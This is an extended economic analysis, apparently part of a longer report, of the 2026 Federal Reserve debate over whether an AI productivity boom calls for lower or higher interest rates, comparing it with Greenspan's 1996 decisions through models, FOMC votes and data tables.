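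Williams chose not to speculate about whether AI fits this account. The filter uses only past productivity data. In 1996 beliefs lagged behind the technology, but investors today are paying for gains that the figures don't yet show, so slow recognition can't describe their beliefs.

### A surprise boom and an expected one

Goolsbee's argument in May 2026 centred on that difference. He asked whether the economy was more like 1995, when a productivity surge had begun but few people had noticed, or like 1999, when everyone was celebrating it. In the first case the Fed has room for lower rates, and in the second it should be readier to raise them. Dawn's *Rising productivity could fuel inflation* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The bigger the hype, the more rates would need to rise". Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* reports that he worried about "counting-the-chickens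 type of behavior".

The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) gives the calculations behind his speech. Its economists used a small model without capital, in which wages and prices adjust slowly and the central bank follows a Taylor rule that moves with r*. They raised productivity growth by one percentage point a year for ten years and ran the model twice.

In the surprise version, people wrongly expect each year that growth will return to normal, so r* doesn't change. Wages lag behind productivity, so costs fall and inflation drops. Output also rises above potential, which would call for a higher rate, but the fall in inflation matters more, and the policy rate is about 0.75 percentage points lower for as long as the surge lasts. In the other version, everyone knows from the start that productivity will grow faster for ten years. Inflation and output behave much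 as before, but the policy rate rises by about 0.5 percentage points.

Inflation and output are nearly the same in both runs, so almost all of the 1.25-point difference between the two policy rates must come from r*. This is fairly close to the one-for-one relation.

The economists also simulated the expected boom with a central bank that ignores r* and reacts only when it sees inflation or overheating. Inflation then rises instead of falling and stays above normal for about five years, and the policy rate ends up higher than if the bank had raised it at the start. In a surprise boom, though, a central bank can lower rates as inflation falls without knowing that productivity is the cause. That is roughly how the members who doubted Greenspan came to vote with him.

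Christopher Waller, a Fed governor who shared the panel with Goolsbee, doubted that expected wealth has much effect on spending. People may be slow to change their habits, and many can't borrow against the income they expect. The Chicago Fed economists added both features to their model, assuming that habits are strong and that a third of households spend only what they earn, and the policy rate still rose in the expected boom. They report that it rises even when 99% of households can't borrow or save, because the few who can are enough to determine the interest rate in the model.

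This only partly answers Waller, whose point was about size. The result holds with 1% of households setting the interest rate, which shows how heavily the model relies on their foresight. The economists concede that the result might not hold if many better-off families, with their money tied up in houses or college funds, also spent all their income.

The New York and Chicago models also differ on inflation in an expected boom. Inflation barely moves in the New York model but falls substantially in the Chicago model, where firms cut prices early because they know their costs will drop. Real rates rise from the start in both models. A central bank could therefore need a higher rate even as inflation falls, which would be difficult to explain to the public.

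Goolsbee's argument requires people to be confident about the future. According to the Hoover Institution's account of the conference where he presented the model, he later agreed that uncertainty about AI's effects might be a reason to wait and see. But he also told a Bank of Japan conference that a shortage of oil or other supplies "makes the problem worse", Reuters reported. Such a shortage lowers income today but not the income people expect in ten years, so expected growth is higher and people want to borrow more, which raises r*.

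### Paulson's three long-run rates

Goolsbee's model covers the years of the boom. Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, examined where the policy rate would settle afterwards in *Monetary Policy and Productivity* (2026). She described three outcomes and gave a long-run policy rate for each. These rates are nominal, so r* as used here is two percentage points lower.

| Scenario | Long-run productivity growth | Long-run policy rate | r* |
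|---|---|---|---|
| Low: recent gains were post-pandemic adjustments | 1% to 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Medium: AI brings a surge of three to five years | about 2.25% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| High: AI raises growth for good | noticeably above 2.25% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

She took these rates from FOMC members' projections rather than from a formula. The first is their median before the pandemic, the second their median in March 2026, and the third the upper end of their usual range that month. Between the low and medium scenarios, growth rises by about one percentage point and the policy rate by 0.6 points. Under the one-for-one relation, the rate would rise as much as growth, so either the members think growth affects r* less than that or they expect other forces to hold r* down.

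Paulson said she didn't know which scenario was most likely and that it would take years to find out. She was surprised by how closely private forecasters agreed on the long-run rate, even though their forecasts of productivity growth varied widely. The spread of views inside the FOMC had doubled since before the pandemic, while the spread among private forecasters had stayed the same or narrowed. If investors have all settled on one number, evidence for a different scenario could move financial markets sharply.

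Her advice for the present depends more on inflation than on productivity. When a burst of growth could reflect either new capacity or overheating, she would wait if inflation were at 2%, but would give more weight to overheating if inflation had been above 2% for some time. She draws on two lessons from the late 1990s. One is that a central bank's credibility supports growth as well as helping to control inflation. The public trusted Greenspan's Fed to act if inflation rose, so the Fed could wait. The other is that a central bank judges such cases better when inflation and employment start near its goals.

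The first lesson fits what happened in 1996, when the Committee thought it could correct a mistake with a small increase a few months later. But her account simplifies the history. She puts inflation at 2% when the period began, but consumer price inflation was still about 3% in 1996. She praises the Fed for holding rates steady and notes that they eventually came down, but doesn't mention the six increases that followed the cuts of 1998.

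### If the gains go to the owners of AI

The models so far treat the population as one household, or as households that all gain from growth. But AI might raise productivity while many workers earn less. Musalem notes in a footnote that this could lower r*. If AI displaces workers, income moves to the owners of capital, who save more of it than workers do, and the extra saving pushes r* down.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) sets out the first step of the argument. Average pay is output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income, so

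wage growth ≈ productivity growth − percentage fall in labour's share

Suppose AI raises output per worker by 3% while labour's share of income falls by 5%, from 60% to 57%. The average wage then drops by about 2%. In the paper's model, more AI always raises output per worker, but it raises wages only if AI and labour complement each other sufficiently. If AI is a perfect substitute for workers, wages fall. Under the paper's main assumptions, wages rise by less than productivity, and income shifts towards capital.

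A shift of income is therefore quite likely in this model, but r* falls only if the extra saving exceeds what firms want to borrow, and AI firms currently want to borrow a great deal. Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist, argued at the Hoover conference that AI should raise the real rate because somebody has to provide the savings that the investment will need. The two views may apply to different periods. In the BIS's demand bottleneck, r* first rises with investment and falls only after workers have lost enough income to limit sales.

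Displacement also makes unemployment harder to interpret. Suppose unemployment rises by half a point. If the central bank attributes the rise to weak demand, it cuts its rate by half a point under the simple rule. But if the unemployed lack the skills for the jobs on offer, the natural rate of unemployment has risen too, and the higher unemployment is no reason to cut. A lower r* would still be a reason, but the central bank would have to detect it separately.

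### How much of the boom people expect

Most of the disagreement between Greenspan's argument and Goolsbee's comes down to two numbers: how much extra growth arrives and how much people expect. The Chicago Fed's two simulations can be combined to show the effect of each. Responses in models of this kind are roughly proportional to the size of the shock, which gives

change in policy rate ≈ 1.25 × expected extra growth − 0.75 × actual extra growth

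This extrapolates from two results and assumes that people keep their expectations for ten years, even if those expectations turn out to be wrong. In reality, people would revise them.

| Actual extra growth a year | Expected extra growth a year | Change in policy rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | None | −0.75 points |
| 1 point | 0.6 points | None |
| 1 point | 1 point | +0.5 points |
| 0.5 points | 1 point | +0.9 points |
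| None | 1 point | +1.25 points |

The central bank should cut interest rates if people expect less than about three fifths of the productivity boom, hold them if people expect about that much, and raise them if people expect more. The largest rate increases are at the bottom of the table, where people expect productivity gains that never happen.

The formula supports the first half of Goolsbee's comparison with the 1990s better than the second. Williams puts productivity growth at about 3% during the boom and 1.5% in slow periods. At the start of 1999, professional forecasters had raised their long-run estimate by only 0.1 points since 1995, so the formula would have justified a policy rate about a point lower. By early 2000 they had raised it by 0.8 points, and the formula gives almost no change. Forecasters' beliefs alone cannot explain why the Fed needed to raise its rate to 6.5%. The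 argument that people expected a boom in 1999 depends on shareholders having been far more optimistic than economists, as Stockton thought and share prices suggest.

Surveys cited at the Hoover conference put the expected gain from AI at about one percentage point a year over the next decade. The median estimate in the BIS bulletin is half that. If both are right, the economy is in the fourth row, and the policy rate should be higher because of AI. But people who say in a survey that AI will make the country richer may not be spending as though they expect to become richer themselves. If they aren't, the expected growth that matters for the policy rate is much lower than the surveys imply.

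## The Federal Reserve's dispute over AI and interest rates in 2026

Before Kevin Warsh became Fed chairman in May 2026, he argued that AI would add more to the economy's capacity than to its spending, so the Fed could lower interest rates. He cited Greenspan as his precedent. In September, he announced a rate increase that every voting member of the FOMC had supported.

### Warsh's case for lower rates

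Warsh was a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011 and had a reputation for worrying about inflation. According to Wiseman (2026), in *’90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House*, he objected to some of the Fed's efforts to push rates down after the financial crisis, when unemployment was above 9%, and warned of inflation that never came.

By November 2025 he had changed sides. In *The Federal Reserve's Broken Leadership*, a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, Warsh (2025) blamed the Fed's leaders for holding back Americans' pay and purchasing power. He called AI "a significant disinflationary force". The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, quotes that phrase as the core of his thinking on monetary policy. He also said the Fed should drop its forecast of stagflation, which is weak growth with high inflation.

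In an interview that December, Warsh said Greenspan had concluded in the 1990s, "based on anecdotes and rather esoteric data", that rates need not rise, and that the result was a stronger economy with more stable prices. *Trump’s Fed chair pick argues there’s one key reason to lower rates* (2026) describes this argument as asking the Fed to take the same leap of faith on AI that it took on the internet. Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* covered another interview, in which Warsh predicted that the best companies would do "unimaginable" things within a year. He thought economists would have to rely on anecdotes to see it.

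Warsh's argument also assumed strong gains in supply with only limited effects on demand, as David Doyle, head of economics at Macquarie Group, noticed at Warsh's confirmation hearing. Doyle explained in InvestmentNews' *For Kevin Warsh, all-powerful AI equals ‘American Ingenuity’* that this combination would lower inflation. He doubted the assumption about demand, because high productivity and profits have usually set off a surge in investment.

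President Donald Trump, who chose Warsh on 30 January 2026, wanted large rate cuts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that month that Trump was looking for "an open, Greenspan-like mind", and that the country could repeat the boom of the 1990s if it were not "encumbered by a Federal Reserve which throws the brakes on". Bessent came close to claiming that low rates would make a productivity boom possible, which went further than Warsh's claim that such a boom would make low rates safe.

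The 1990s provide little support for Bessent's claim. Wiseman notes that the American economy grew by more than 4% every year from 1997 to 2000. But the policy rate never fell below 4.75% in those years, and the real rate was about 3% when the fast growth began.

### The replies

Greenspan had resisted raising rates, whereas Warsh was using his example to argue for cutting them. Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed made this objection to reporters in the last week of February 2026. *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates* (Yung, 27 February) quotes him as saying that the argument in the 1990s "wasn't 'should we cut rates because productivity growth is high?'" Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had advised President Barack Obama, made the same point in the Financial Times that month.

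If new capacity lowers the right policy rate, whether the Fed should hold or cut depends on the current rate. Warsh's case was weaker than Greenspan's on this test too. In September 1996 the real policy rate was above 2%. In February 2026 the policy rate was about 3.6% and inflation was close to 3%, so the real rate was little more than half a percent. Greenspan had much more room to cut but didn't ask for a cut.

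Dario Perkins, an economist at the research firm TS Lombard, complained that Warsh and Bessent had in mind "the dovish 1995/96 version of Greenspan" and forgot that Greenspan raised rates in 1999 and 2000. That omission matters for AI because r* seems to have risen during the 1990s boom. According to Yung, a model that John Williams helped to develop estimates that it rose by one percentage point, to above 3.5% in 2000. Such estimates have wide margins of error, but if AI has a similar effect, the right policy rate will be higher late in the AI boom than it was at the start.

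Yung also points to the early 2000s, after the boom, when productivity was growing quickly and inflation was low, so the Fed kept rates low, and house prices and borrowing soared. When Greenspan died in 2026 at age 100, the Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* urged Warsh's Fed to learn from the failures of his chairmanship as well as its successes.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor, went further than Goolsbee in a speech in February. Like Broaddus in 1997, he expected borrowing by firms and optimistic workers to push rates up. "The AI boom is unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates," he concluded. That winter, Bernard Connolly wrote in the magazine The International Economy that both Greenspan and Warsh misunderstood "the importance of time and of sequencing". In his view, the real interest rate should move with the return firms expect on their investments, so a boom in expected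 returns calls for a higher rate today.

Other economists doubted that AI had raised productivity at all. Joe Brusuelas of the consulting firm RSM attributed the gains of 2025 to automation that companies had bought during and after the pandemic, when they couldn't find enough workers. Martin Baily, who chaired President Bill Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, expected firms to take a long time to reorganise around AI and retrain their staff. Jai Kedia of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, backed Warsh's plans to reform the Fed but warned against early rate cuts in *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform* (MarketWatch, 8 May 2026).

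### What the critics left unanswered

The critics knew the history of the 1990s better than the administration did, but they had no good answer on timing. In the 1990s the Fed's staff underestimated supply growth for years, and Williams's statistical filter would also be slow to detect a faster trend. If a central bank waits for productivity statistics to confirm an AI boom, the boom might be well advanced before they do.

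Warsh (2026) also cited some suggestive figures in *In Our Time*, his speech at the Fed's annual Jackson Hole conference on 28 August. Profits at the large companies in the S&P 500 index had grown by more than 20% in a year. Margins were wide, wages were rising moderately, and output was solid although the labour supply was barely growing. Greenspan had inferred hidden productivity gains from a similar combination of wide margins and contained costs.

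In 1996, however, hidden productivity gains helped explain why low unemployment was not raising inflation. Inflation in 2026 was high and had risen during the year, so there was no low inflation to explain. Wide profit margins are also weaker evidence of productivity gains in an AI boom, because a company that sells scarce chips can widen its margin by charging more. Warsh himself expected the leading firms to take their early gains as margins and market share, and gains kept as profit do not lower prices.

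The simple policy rule can be used to estimate how much extra capacity Warsh's case required. With September's core inflation and unemployment, and the r* of 1.1% implied by the FOMC's median projection in March, the rule supported holding the policy rate at 3.6% only if the natural rate of unemployment was 2.8%, or 1.4 points below the Committee's own estimate of 4.2%. A cut would have required an even lower natural rate of unemployment. Greenspan's decision to hold rates in 1996 required one only about 0.9 points below the middle of his staff's range.

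At his confirmation hearing, Warsh acknowledged that the Fed lacked the data to count on AI lowering inflation, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Reserve Nominee Warsh Says AI Is Reshaping the Economy*. He made better data one of his aims.

### From holding to raising rates again

The FOMC cut its policy rate to a range of 3.5% to 3.75% in December 2025 and left it there until September 2026. In April, under Powell, Governor Stephen Miran wanted another cut, while three regional presidents objected to wording that hinted at cuts to come (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). Warsh's first meeting as chairman ended on 17 June with another hold (CBS News, *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady amid resurgent inflation*).

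| Meeting | Policy rate afterwards | Views on the Committee |
|---|---|---|
| April | 3.5% to 3.75% | One member for a cut, three against hinting at cuts |
| 17 June | 3.5% to 3.75% | Warsh's first meeting as chairman |
| 29 July | 3.5% to 3.75% | A "good majority" for waiting, in Warsh's words |
| 16 September | 3.75% to 4% | Unanimous for an increase |
| 28 October | 3.75% to 4% | Ten for holding, two for an increase |

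When Warsh spoke at Jackson Hole, inflation on the Fed's preferred measure, the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), was 3.7% over the previous 12 months and 4.1% at an annual rate over the previous six. He said the Fed had "work to do" unless it was confident that underlying inflation was moving to 2% clearly and fast enough. His test did not include productivity. He also said that the Fed can observe activity but can only infer supply, and that his advisers on AI would have no influence on current decisions.

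The increase of 16 September was the Fed's first since 2023. Irwin (2026) reports in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* that inflation had been above 2% for more than five years and had picked up again after the war with Iran pushed up energy prices. Trump had threatened to cut off trade with many countries unless rates came down. Warsh told reporters that the summer's figures did not show a meaningful improvement in underlying inflation, and that the Committee had "removed a dose of accommodation". Of the 18 officials who submitted projections, 12 expected one more increase by the end of the year and four expected two.

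The committees of 1996 and 2026 both gave more weight to current prices than to a theory about productivity, which is a different parallel from the one Warsh had drawn. In 1996 most members would not raise rates on a forecast of inflation while inflation was low, and in 2026 most would not keep rates down on a forecast of disinflation while inflation was high.

The September projections were still quite optimistic. The median official expected inflation to fall from 3.7% in 2026 to 2.3% in 2027, with one more quarter-point increase in the policy rate and then no change through 2027. Lower energy prices could produce much of that decline in inflation. Officials do not say in their projections how much they expect AI to contribute, so some may have been relying on AI.

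On 28 October the Committee voted ten to two to hold the rate. Governor Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, voted for a quarter-point increase. It was the first time since 1992 that a governor and a regional president had dissented in the same direction. Consumer prices had risen 3.7% in the year to September. Warsh said most of his colleagues thought the "monetary medicine" was starting to work, but they had reached no firm conclusions.

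The Committee held rates six days before the midterm elections, much as it had in September 1996, six weeks before a presidential election. But Warsh justified the wait by the need to see what the September increase had done, not by new productive capacity. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the jobs site Indeed and formerly at the Richmond Fed, thought the wait would be short because the inflation data had worsened since September. Warsh also announced that some future meetings would cover strategy and include no rate decision, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). A committee that prefers small steps takes longer to correct a mistake when it makes fewer decisions a year.

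EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026) reported on 20 November that the minutes of the October meeting showed broad support for further rate increases. By then Christopher Waller was backing a possible quarter-point rise in December and had not ruled out a larger one. He had doubted Goolsbee's theory that people spend the gains from AI in advance, so an official could want higher rates in 2026 without accepting that theory.

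Warsh still believes in AI. At one of his press conferences as chairman, he said strong productivity-led growth was "not something that we fear, but something we embrace". Ethan Harris, in *My Warsh decoder ring*, takes the remark as a sign that Warsh was keeping his argument for rate cuts but no longer asking for them. Goolsbee or Barr could equally have made the remark, since they also welcome faster productivity growth, though they expect it to raise r*.

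### AI's part in the price rises

Inflation accelerated again in October, according to government figures published in the second week of November, and smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record. In *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, Rugaber (2026) reported for the Associated Press that several Fed officials responded by blaming AI for part of the problem. Builders of data centres were buying so many chips and electronic components, and so much copper and electricity, that other buyers had to pay more. Makers of phones and computers then passed on the cost.

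Goolsbee had described a more local version of this in February. He said data-centre projects had left Cedar Rapids, Iowa, short of workers who install heating and cooling systems, and competition for resources was driving up farmland prices.

It is hard to tell how much of the inflation comes from AI. More expensive electronics have a limited direct effect because households spend little of their budgets on them. If phones and computers made up 1% of spending and their prices rose by 30%, they would add 0.3 percentage points to inflation, while PCE inflation in the summer was 1.7 points above target. Electricity takes a larger share of household budgets, but prices were also rising for reasons unrelated to AI, mainly the war.

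Warsh's breakdown also suggests a wider inflation problem. He divided the PCE index into 199 goods and services and found that the prices of 54% of them had risen by more than 3% over a year, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. Higher chip prices directly affect only a few of those items, but AI could be contributing to the rest by adding to total spending. Warsh estimated that the AI build-out accounted for more than half of the growth in business investment in 2026, and investment in equipment and intangible assets such as software had risen by about 9% in a year.

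The appropriate interest rate depends on which of these effects is larger, and a central bank can't tell that from smartphone prices. A shortage of memory chips raises some prices but should ease when manufacturers expand, so a central bank can reasonably wait it out as long as the public still trusts it to control inflation. If AI investment and stock market gains are pushing total spending above the economy's capacity, waiting makes the problem worse.

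### The task force and its conference

Warsh had set up a separate process for studying AI. On 17 June he announced five task forces to review the Fed's communications, balance sheet, data, and inflation framework, and the effects of technology on productivity and jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists three leaders for the technology task force: Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic; and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive who heads its Xbox business.

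Six senators complained to Warsh on 12 August that all three leaders of the task force had direct financial ties to the AI industry. Their *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026) asked him to add people who had no such ties and could speak for workers. Warsh had told a Senate hearing in July that one of the leaders was an academic, and later that month he said he had looked for experts who might disagree with one another. He assured a congressman that the Fed would still make the decisions and was "not outsourcing anything", FedScoop reported. Harris criticised the task force as a group of true believers who would tell Warsh what he already thought.

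The task force held a conference at the San Francisco Fed on 16 November to collect evidence from executives and economists. The Fed's invitation called AI "super intelligence (SI)" (San Francisco Fed, *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference*, 2026) because Trump had signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to use that term.

Several executives offered the kind of anecdote that Warsh had recommended. Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said AI had made his engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80%. The second figure follows from the first, since an engineer who works five times as fast needs a fifth of the time for each feature. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe said twice as many new businesses were launching on its platform each week as a year earlier. Erik Wexler, head of the health system Providence,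 said software that transcribes appointments saved some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. Brown (2026) reports all three accounts in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*.

This evidence resembles Greenspan's anecdotes and has the same weaknesses. Engineers who write features faster do not raise Affirm's output fivefold, because the company still needs borrowers. Some of Stripe's new businesses may take customers from older ones. Wexler's example is the most useful for the economy as a whole, since health care is large and has been slow to improve. However, the hours doctors save add to output only if they use them to see more patients.

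Andreessen, supposedly one of the believers, was cautious. He told the conference that AI's economic impact would disappoint both the utopians and the doomers. He argued that innovation quickly lowers prices in industries such as technology and media, while regulation and weak competition hold back health care, education and housing, where Americans spend much of their money. Productivity growth "just simply may not grow very much", he said. As a technology investor, he has reasons to argue for deregulation, but his conclusion does not help the case for lower rates. If he is right, AI will increase supply only slightly, and the spending on data centres has already happened. Jones, whose work with Tonetti supports a similar conclusion, attended but did not speak, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

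Warsh opened the conference with three scenarios that the Fed's staff had begun to model. He called them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts", according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026).

| Scenario | Output | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and owners of capital share the gains | Grows persistently faster than its long-run average | Stays near full employment |
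| AI displaces workers | Also grows faster than average | Rises above the level consistent with full employment |
| AI disappoints investors | Slows as share prices fall, then recovers without the productivity gains | Rises more notably |

He said many other outcomes were possible, "probably including one that will prove most accurate" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*).

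Warsh did not attach an interest rate to any scenario, but the relation between growth and r* suggests how rates might differ among them. In the first, r* rises with expected growth. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, had likewise said on 13 November that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates over time even if inflation fell. Shared gains could still allow lower rates for a while if they came as a surprise, but investors have been betting on AI for years. In the second scenario, the right rate depends on how much of the extra unemployment cheaper credit could cure. The case for cuts is clearest in the third, where spending falls and lowers r*. The strongest argument for cutting rates is therefore that AI might fail, which is close to the opposite of what Warsh argued in 2025.

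The scenarios also leave out the problem the Fed had that month. None of them shows spending on AI outrunning capacity and raising inflation before the productivity gains arrive, a sequence Aldasoro and colleagues had warned of in July. Rugaber noticed that Warsh did not mention inflation.

However, Warsh's tone had changed over the year. On 1 July he told a conference in Sintra, Portugal, that AI was a "paradigm shift" for monetary policy and would probably make the United States "a big winner in the medium-term", according to The Pulse of NH's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh says US likely ‘big winner’ in AI race* (2026). By 16 October he was calling AI a "shock" and warning of a "very bumpy" path, ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026) reported. In San Francisco he said that productivity growth had been reasonably strong but "hasn't yet broken out definitively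 and structurally to the upside". He was now citing the official figures as a reason for caution, although he had praised Greenspan for refusing to treat them as conclusive in 1996.

Warsh asked all five task forces to deliver their recommendations by the end of 2026, though he said in October that some might be late. EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026) reported on 21 November that the productivity group still had to settle who would gain from AI. Warsh had asked whether the benefits would go to workers, to consumers through lower prices, or to the owners of capital. The answer affects interest rates because lower prices would reduce inflation directly, higher wages would mostly add to spending, and higher profits would add to saving unless firms invested them in more AI.

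### The December meeting

The FOMC will announce its next decision on 9 December 2026. On the morning of 4 December, futures prices implied a 94.6% chance of a quarter-point increase, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Price 94.6% Chance of a 25-Basis-Point Fed Hike Dec. 9* (2026). That would raise the policy rate to a range of 4% to 4.25%, half a point above its level when Warsh took office.

Investors kept to that view despite a poor jobs report the same day. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 86,000, and statisticians revised the total for the previous two months down by 78,000. Yet unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4%, as ABC News' *What does the weak jobs report mean for interest rates?* (2026) reported. Analysts thought the figures made a half-point rise in December very unlikely and another increase in January less likely.

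A committee looking for the effects of AI could read too much into that report. Fewer jobs might mean that firms were replacing workers with software, but displaced workers who kept looking for work would have pushed unemployment up. Warsh had offered a simpler explanation in August, that monthly job gains are bound to be small when the supply of labour barely grows. If he is right, weak hiring does not show that the economy has spare capacity and gives the Committee little reason to put off a rate increase.

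## How the conditions of 2026 differ from those of 1996

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) raised its estimate of productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%. It also raised its estimate of growth over the year to that quarter from 2.1% (BLS, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*) to 2.4% (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*). The current estimate for the year to the third quarter of 1996 is 2.5%, so productivity grew at almost the same rate in both periods.

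Core inflation drifted down through 1996, but in October 2026 it reached 3.3%, a three-year high, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis put total inflation at 3.8% in *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). Tariffs and energy costs, which CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023* described as soaring, account for part of this inflation. Unemployment is low, at 4.0%, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes November's fall to people leaving the labour market.

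Expectations also differ. In the summer of 1995, the Congressional Budget Office projected growth of 2.3% a year and inflation of 3.3% for the following five years. Growth turned out to be 4.3% and inflation 2.5% (Weidensteiner and Balz, *AI – New Economy 2.0?*, Commerzbank, 2026).

| Condition | 1996 | 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | About 3% (consumer prices), core falling | 3.8% in October (PCE), core 3.3% and rising | St. Louis Fed; BEA |
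| Policy rate | 5.25% from January | 3.75% to 4% since 16 September | St. Louis Fed; Warsh |
| Real policy rate | About 2.25% | About 0.1% in October | Policy rate minus inflation |
| Unemployment | About 5.5% until mid-year, then falling | 4.0% in November | St. Louis Fed; Rainey |
| Productivity growth, year to third quarter | 0.4% as first reported, 2.5% after revision | 2.1% as first reported, 2.4% after revision | St. Louis Fed; BLS; Mutikani |
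| Federal budget balance | Improving | Improvement absent or reversed (May) | Musalem |
| Trade | Expanding | Tariffs raising prices (November) | Musalem; Xinhua |
| Energy prices | Rising late in the year | Soaring (September) | St. Louis Fed; CBS News |
| Was a boom expected? | No: official forecast of 2.3% growth (1995) | Yes: economists expect significant gains from AI (December) | Weidensteiner and Balz; Mutikani |

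The real policy rate is about two percentage points lower than in 1996, but this overstates how much looser policy is, because estimates of r* have also fallen. The model Williams helped develop estimates that r* was roughly 2.5% before the 1990s boom, slightly above the real rate of 1996. FOMC members' March 2026 projections implied an r* of 1.1%, one point above October's real rate. Measured against r*, policy in 2026 is therefore looser by perhaps three quarters of a point, which is less than the uncertainty in either r* estimate.

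Low unemployment gave the FOMC more cause for alarm in 1996 than it does in 2026. The August 1996 rate of 5.1% was at least 0.4 percentage points below the staff's range for the natural rate, whereas the 2026 rate of 4.0% is only 0.2 points below the FOMC's estimate of 4.2%.

But the American labour force was growing in the 1990s, whereas it shrank by 1 million, or roughly 0.6%, in the year to November 2026. If hours worked fell at the same rate, productivity growth of 2.4% would raise potential output by only 1.8% a year, less than the 2% that Prell assumed in July 1996. Hours actually rose by 0.2% in the year to the second quarter, according to BLS's *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026), but a shrinking workforce can't keep increasing its hours. Much of the recent productivity gain has made up for missing workers rather than creating spare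 capacity.

### What else held inflation down in the 1990s

Musalem lists several forces besides productivity that reduced inflation in the 1990s. The federal budget improved, reaching surplus in 1998, so the government competed less with firms and households for goods and savings. Defence spending fell after the Cold War, which accounts for some of that improvement. Trade, migration and capital flows expanded, bringing cheaper imports and more workers. A severe recession in Asia then cut commodity prices sharply.

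He argues that these forces are now absent or reversed. He gives no figures, but the evidence on trade and energy supports him. Warsh also noted in September that many key commodity prices had risen since August.

The Asian crisis began in 1997, so it can't explain why inflation stayed low in the months after the FOMC's September 1996 decision. It helped the Fed later, when unemployment was falling below 5% and prices might otherwise have risen.

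Productivity cannot have caused most of the decade's fall in inflation. Consumer price inflation dropped from over 6% in 1990 to around 3% in late 1991, years before productivity accelerated. Only the later fall in core inflation, from about 3% to about 2%, came late enough for productivity to have contributed. Stockton estimated that corrections to the price index accounted for about 0.3 percentage points of that fall, leaving about 0.7 points for productivity, cheap imports, slower growth in benefit costs and other factors.

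Productivity could have accounted for all of the remaining 0.7 points. In 1998, productivity at nonfinancial corporations grew at twice its 1971–95 average rate, and unit labour costs barely rose. If productivity had grown at the average rate, the same pay rises would have increased those costs by about 2.1%. This is an upper limit, because firms with slower productivity growth would probably have given smaller raises.

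The inflation of 2000 suggests that productivity growth played a smaller role, since consumer prices rose faster as energy costs increased, even though productivity growth was still strong. But core inflation stayed fairly steady even with unemployment at 4%. Productivity growth thus seems to have done more to keep core inflation from rising than to bring inflation down.

Inflation is rising in 2026 even though productivity is growing about as fast as it was in 1996. The acceleration is also similar, because growth was about equally slow before each pickup. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) puts average growth at 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1996 and 1.6% over roughly the 15 years to 2022. An increase of this size evidently does not guarantee low inflation when other costs are rising.

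One current figure does support Warsh's optimism. Unit labour costs rose only 1.8% in the year to the third quarter, which is compatible with 2% inflation. Prices rose about twice as fast, so the pressure must be coming from energy, tariffs, other materials or wider profit margins. Energy can't be the only cause, because core inflation excludes it. If these costs and margins stopped rising, inflation could fall without a squeeze on wages.

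### Productivity growth since 2023

American productivity grew by 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025 (a first estimate), according to figures published by CME Group, the futures exchange operator. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left its output estimates unchanged. This raised measured productivity, and the bureau increased its estimate of average productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

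Quarterly growth has been very uneven.

| Quarter | Productivity growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 5.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 2.1% |
| Q3 2026 | 4.9% |

About half of the productivity growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 came in that final quarter. Growth in the previous three quarters averaged 1.5%, no higher than the old trend. Mutikani suggests that the surge could explain why hiring was sluggish while GDP grew quickly, but neither the surge nor the sluggish hiring shows that AI was the cause.

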